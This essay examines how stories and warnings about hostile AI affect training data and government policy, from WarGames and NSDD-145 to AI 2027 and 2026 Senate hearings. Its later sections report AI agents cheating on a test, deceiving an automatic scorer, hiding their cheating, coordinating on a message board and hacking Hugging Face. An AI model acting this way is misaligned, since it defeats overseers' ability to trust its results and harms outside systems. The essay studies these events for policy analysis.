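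If text about hostile AI can make models worse, people who warn about hostile AI may be contributing to what they fear. Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout, raised this worry in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025), two months before the blackmail test. He told Transformer that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real.

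Turner notes that the misbehaviour researchers find looks suspiciously like what people had predicted online. He offers three explanations: the predictions may have been right, researchers may find only what they are looking for, or the models may have learned the behaviour from the predictions. The resemblance alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct. But a model can learn behaviour from a description. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When told in a prompt that it was Latent's AI, the model answered in German.

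An obvious objection is that people can't prevent a danger they aren't allowed to discuss. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, agreed with Turner's argument but asked him to make clear that people should still be free to write about misaligned AI. Turner added a note saying that the place to intervene is AI training, not human conversation, and that self-censorship would make no difference among trillions of other words. Another commenter, Martin Randall, argued that the warnings would have been a mistake only if human writing were otherwise safe to train on. If ordinary human writing can also produce a hostile model, people need to know that. Human writing has also included hostile AI since at least *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so avoiding the subject now would not remove it.

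Randall's argument is good, but it treats the harm as all or nothing. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, a model that had seen very little text about AI still made misaligned choices on 31% of the questions from articles, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. Even if some of those choices were guesses, writing about AI accounted for only part of the problem. The experiment also gives developers a better option than asking people to stop writing about what could go wrong. Adding examples of AI behaving well, equal to about 1% of the training text, helped far more than removing 9% of the text. Many of those examples described the harmful option before the AI rejected it, so a company using this method needs people to have written about such harms. Tice and colleagues also relied on such writing, including *AI 2027*, to generate their test questions.

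Developers can also label stories about harmful AI as bad examples instead of deleting them. *AI 2027*'s writers have suggested giving a model a million stories about AIs that cooperate with people, and one organisation received $5,000 to look into an AI fiction publishing house. These steps are up to the companies that choose the training text, which can take them regardless of what novelists and researchers write.

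The case for leaving material out of training data is stronger for technical details than for stories or general warnings. Alek Westover of Redwood Research argues that developers should exclude discussions of security measures, so that a model would have to work out how to get around them itself and would be more likely to make a mistake that people notice. Descriptions of tests raise a similar problem because they can help a model recognise when it is being tested. After the Jones Foods episode, Anthropic began adding a machine-readable marker to the transcripts it publishes so that developers can find them and exclude them from training.

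## Films and scenarios in government decisions

Government officials know these stories too, and reporters like to say that one of them changed a policy. Whether that is true depends on how the story is supposed to have influenced the policy. A film can lead an official to ask a question that nobody at that level was asking. An official can also treat the plot as information and take the answer from it. Or the film can help win support for a policy that officials already wanted. The same film may have more than one of these effects, but only treating the plot as information is a mistake in itself.

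### *WarGames* and the 1984 directive

In *WarGames*, a teenager unwittingly breaks into a computer at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, and nearly starts World War III. The film opened on 3 June 1983, and President Ronald Reagan watched it the next night at Camp David. According to *How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*, an oral history in MEL Magazine, Lawrence Lasker, one of the film's writers, had arranged the screening. His parents had often had the Reagans to dinner.

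The fullest account of what followed is *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016), which draws on interviews with participants and documents from the Reagan Library. The following Wednesday, Reagan met his security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks with the Soviet Union. He put down his notes and described the film's plot in detail, while some of the lawmakers suppressed smiles. Then he asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". After 15 months of memos and studies within the government, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on computer security, on 17 September 1984.

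Vessey got his answer from Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), rather than from the film. Latham knew that the NSA had long been hacking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and reasoned that other countries could someday do the same to the United States. His friend Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned in a 1967 paper that once many people could reach a computer from unprotected places, anyone with the right skills could break in.

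Ware had also advised the film's writers. They worried that their plot was impossible because they assumed the military kept its computers off public telephone lines. Ware, who had helped design software for the real NORAD computer, told them that some officers left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends. Kaplan writes that this gave them the confidence to go ahead. *WarGames* was therefore better evidence than most films, at least about the break-in, because the writers had checked that part with an expert and might have dropped it if he had thought it impossible. Ware's warning had made little difference in Washington for 16 years when the president came across the same risk in the film and passed the question to officials who already knew the answer.

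The White House directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), is about foreign governments, terrorists and criminals who intercept or steal information, and it doesn't mention the film. Officials who had taken the film as information would have written about teenagers and missile launches, so the text is good evidence that the answer came from elsewhere.

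It is harder to say whether the government would have issued such a directive without the film. An early draft, also called *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), survives with a CIA cover note. According to the note, a member of the National Security Council's staff had convened a group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August 1983, about eleven weeks after Vessey's answer. That timing fits Kaplan's account, but neither the film nor Reagan's question appears in the note, and governments do revise six-year-old directives without such a prompt. According to the note, the draft had a much wider scope than the 1977 directive because it covered computers as well as telecommunications, and the NSA's role was controversial. Reagan's question may well be why computers were included, though their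 spread was reason enough. The film probably sped up the directive and perhaps broadened it.

Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at the screening, told MEL Magazine that Reagan watched films for entertainment and that they did not change his views on nuclear weapons. This is compatible with Kaplan's account. Reagan had thought about nuclear weapons for years, but he had probably never considered whether somebody could dial into a military computer, so a film could more easily influence his views on that question. Young and Carpenter found that films affected opinions about autonomous weapons only among the most devoted science fiction fans, but a president who is such a fan can influence policy.

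Experts' answers may not be neutral. Latham was also the directive's main author, and he put his former agency in charge of securing computers across the government and beyond it. Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman, objected to giving a spy agency that role inside the United States, and Congress passed a law overriding the directive.

### The film in Congress

A House subcommittee chaired by Dan Glickman showed a short clip from *WarGames* during three days of hearings on computer security in September and October 1983. The witnesses included Ware, security specialists from industry, and officials from the FBI, the Treasury and Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The subcommittee's report, published by the House Committee on Science and Technology as *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984), therefore doesn't support the account in Now I Know's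 *How Matthew Broderick Helped Shape American Computer Law* that legislators used a film in place of expert advice.

The first witness was Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old member of a group of hackers who had got into computers at Los Alamos. The group had created an account there and named it "Joshua", after the access code in *WarGames*. In the film, the main character gets into his school's computer with a stolen password. Patrick explained that hackers often didn't need to steal one, because many owners had never changed the password printed in the manufacturer's manual. The group had got into Los Alamos this way.

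The subcommittee's conclusions differed from the film's plot. Its report found that the greatest threat came from people authorized to use the computers, although the media consistently focused on hackers. Congress had also taken up computer crime before the film. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act of 1981* (1982) records a hearing on a computer-crime bill more than eight months before the film came out. The clip therefore illustrated a problem that legislators were already working on, and probably helped them get attention for it.

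David Kirby, who studies science in cinema, calls this use of films "the WarGames Effect". He told MEL Magazine that scientists often advise on films because they hope to frighten people into supporting their cause. The advisers on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two asteroid films from 1998, wanted to reduce the "giggle factor" that stopped people from taking asteroids seriously. Some scientists have therefore used films to try to make a threat more credible, although a resemblance to fiction can also make a warning easier to dismiss.

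### *Mission: Impossible* and the 2023 order

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring leading AI developers to share safety test results with the government. That morning, *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David with his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed. Reed said that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned", the film would have given him "plenty more to worry about".

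This remark by one aide is good evidence that Biden saw the film, but weak evidence that it influenced the order. Its first half implies that Biden was already worried, and the rest of the article supports that. His Cabinet and his science advisers had each discussed AI at two meetings, and he had met campaigners in San Francisco in June, before the film reached American cinemas. Reed said that Biden had been "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" by fake pictures of himself and his dog, and by software that can imitate a voice from three seconds of sound. The article traces one priority, labelling AI output, to such fakes and to the fear that criminals would use them to cheat older people.

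After watching *WarGames*, Reagan asked a named general a question, and the general later answered it. Boak and O'Brien report no similar exchange after Biden watched *Mission: Impossible*, and none of the provisions they describe depends on a machine like the film's villain. The film may have kept Biden interested in the subject, or Reed may simply have been giving a reporter a good anecdote.

### *AI 2027* as a forecast and a story

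*AI 2027* is harder to classify. It is a forecast, so it can count as evidence in a way that an ordinary film can't, but it is written as a story, with invented companies, a race between the United States and China, and two endings. The detail makes the forecast easy to picture, but it also makes the whole sequence less likely than any of its parts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scenario has ten steps and that each has an 80% chance of happening once the previous one has. The whole story then has about an 11% chance of happening (0.8^10), while the first three steps have a 51% chance. An official who wants outsiders to inspect AI research done largely by AI systems needs only the early steps to be plausible.

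The press soon connected the scenario with older stories. *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), a *New York Times* interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, opens with questions about how fast the AI revolution was happening and when Skynet would be "fully operational". Later that month, Vice President JD Vance told Douthat that he had read the scenario. His remark shows that the scenario reached the top of the government, but not that it changed what he did.

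On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo testified at a Senate hearing on AI agents. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that he described companies putting "AIs in charge of making the AIs that make the AIs". This is a central part of the scenario's plot. In response, the senators argued about whether safeguards would let China get ahead. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that a government that restricts the internet so severely would let rogue agents "go crazy" in its economy.

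Kokotajlo's testimony is better evidence of influence than Vance's remark, since it started a debate among legislators. But he was a former OpenAI researcher who ran an organisation that studies AI's future, so the committee had reasons to invite him besides the story. The debate also shows that writers can't control what officials take from a scenario, since someone who believes in a dangerous race may want either to stop it or to win it.

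### Congress and the incidents of 2026

Legislators began responding to the Hugging Face intrusion within two days of OpenAI admitting that its models were responsible. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called it "extremely alarming". He wanted mandatory safety testing and disclosure of security incidents.

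Senators of both parties wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September. Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent 16 questions and demanded answers by 1 October (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI faces senate probe after Rogue AI agents breach Hugging Face*). He called the company's decisions "reckless" and cited recent warnings about the existential risk of AI (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

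Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, called the events "unprecedented—and surreal". His office's statement, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman After New Reporting* (2026), cites OpenAI's disclosures, outside audits and a *New York Times* article. It doesn't mention films, but it omits some of the conditions under which the events took place. It says the agents "bypassed their safeguards", although OpenAI itself had switched several of them off. Blumenthal also wrote that the agents were concerned about being caught, without saying by whom. The August reports found that they were mostly trying to deceive an automatic scorer, not people. The letter describes the agents' plans to "sacrifice" themselves as a way to create a decoy, but in the best-documented case an agent only ended its run early to help the others.

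The title of the Senate hearing on 30 September, *Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks*, would suit a film. Altman declined to appear. Most of the evidence Liu reports was technical. Chris Painter, METR's president, described the message board and the agents' attempts to hide their cheating, and said that hacking Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of a larger effort to cheat on the test. According to Liu, Painter put the number of agents launched at about 10,000, lower than the tens of thousands in the August reports, but his other figures match them.

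Technical witnesses can also give dramatic answers. Gallego asked Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people can't clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. He explained that researchers had seen one OpenAI model reason in text that was not entirely English and not fully understandable. The short answer is more memorable, but it omits that this was only one model and that its text was partly understandable.

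In the remarks Liu quotes, no senator compares the incident to a film. Films may still have influenced them, since "rogue" was a familiar word for such machines long before the intrusion. But the senators had a real event to discuss and people who had investigated it, so they had less need of a film than Reagan did.

A real event, like a film, can help win support for an existing proposal. Blumenthal concluded that the intrusion showed the need for the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which he and Hawley had introduced the year before. As his office describes it, the bill would make developers send information to the Department of Energy before they deploy an advanced system. But the intrusion happened during a test, and most of the agents ran on a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a duty that begins with deployment would not have covered them. The bill's requirement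 that the department collect data on the likelihood of such incidents is more relevant, as is Hobbhahn's proposal for independent evaluations throughout development, with closer monitoring during training and testing.

Hawley's main proposal was to make developers pay for the damage their systems cause. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that his call for new regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. The legal scholar Paul Ohm told the hearing that criminal laws often require proof of intent, which is difficult when an agent acted by itself. For cases where agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure, he recommended strict liability, which makes a company responsible even if it was not careless. Courts would then not have to decide whether the agents went rogue or the engineers were negligent. The rule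 would have applied to the Hugging Face intrusion only if a court counted the company as critical infrastructure.

The hearing also covered attacks in which people use AI deliberately. Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos said that AI was making attacks on industrial systems faster and easier, though not necessarily inventing new ones. In Monterrey, Mexico, an AI system had directed an attacker towards the network that runs a water utility and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility, unlike Los Alamos in 1983, had changed its default passwords.
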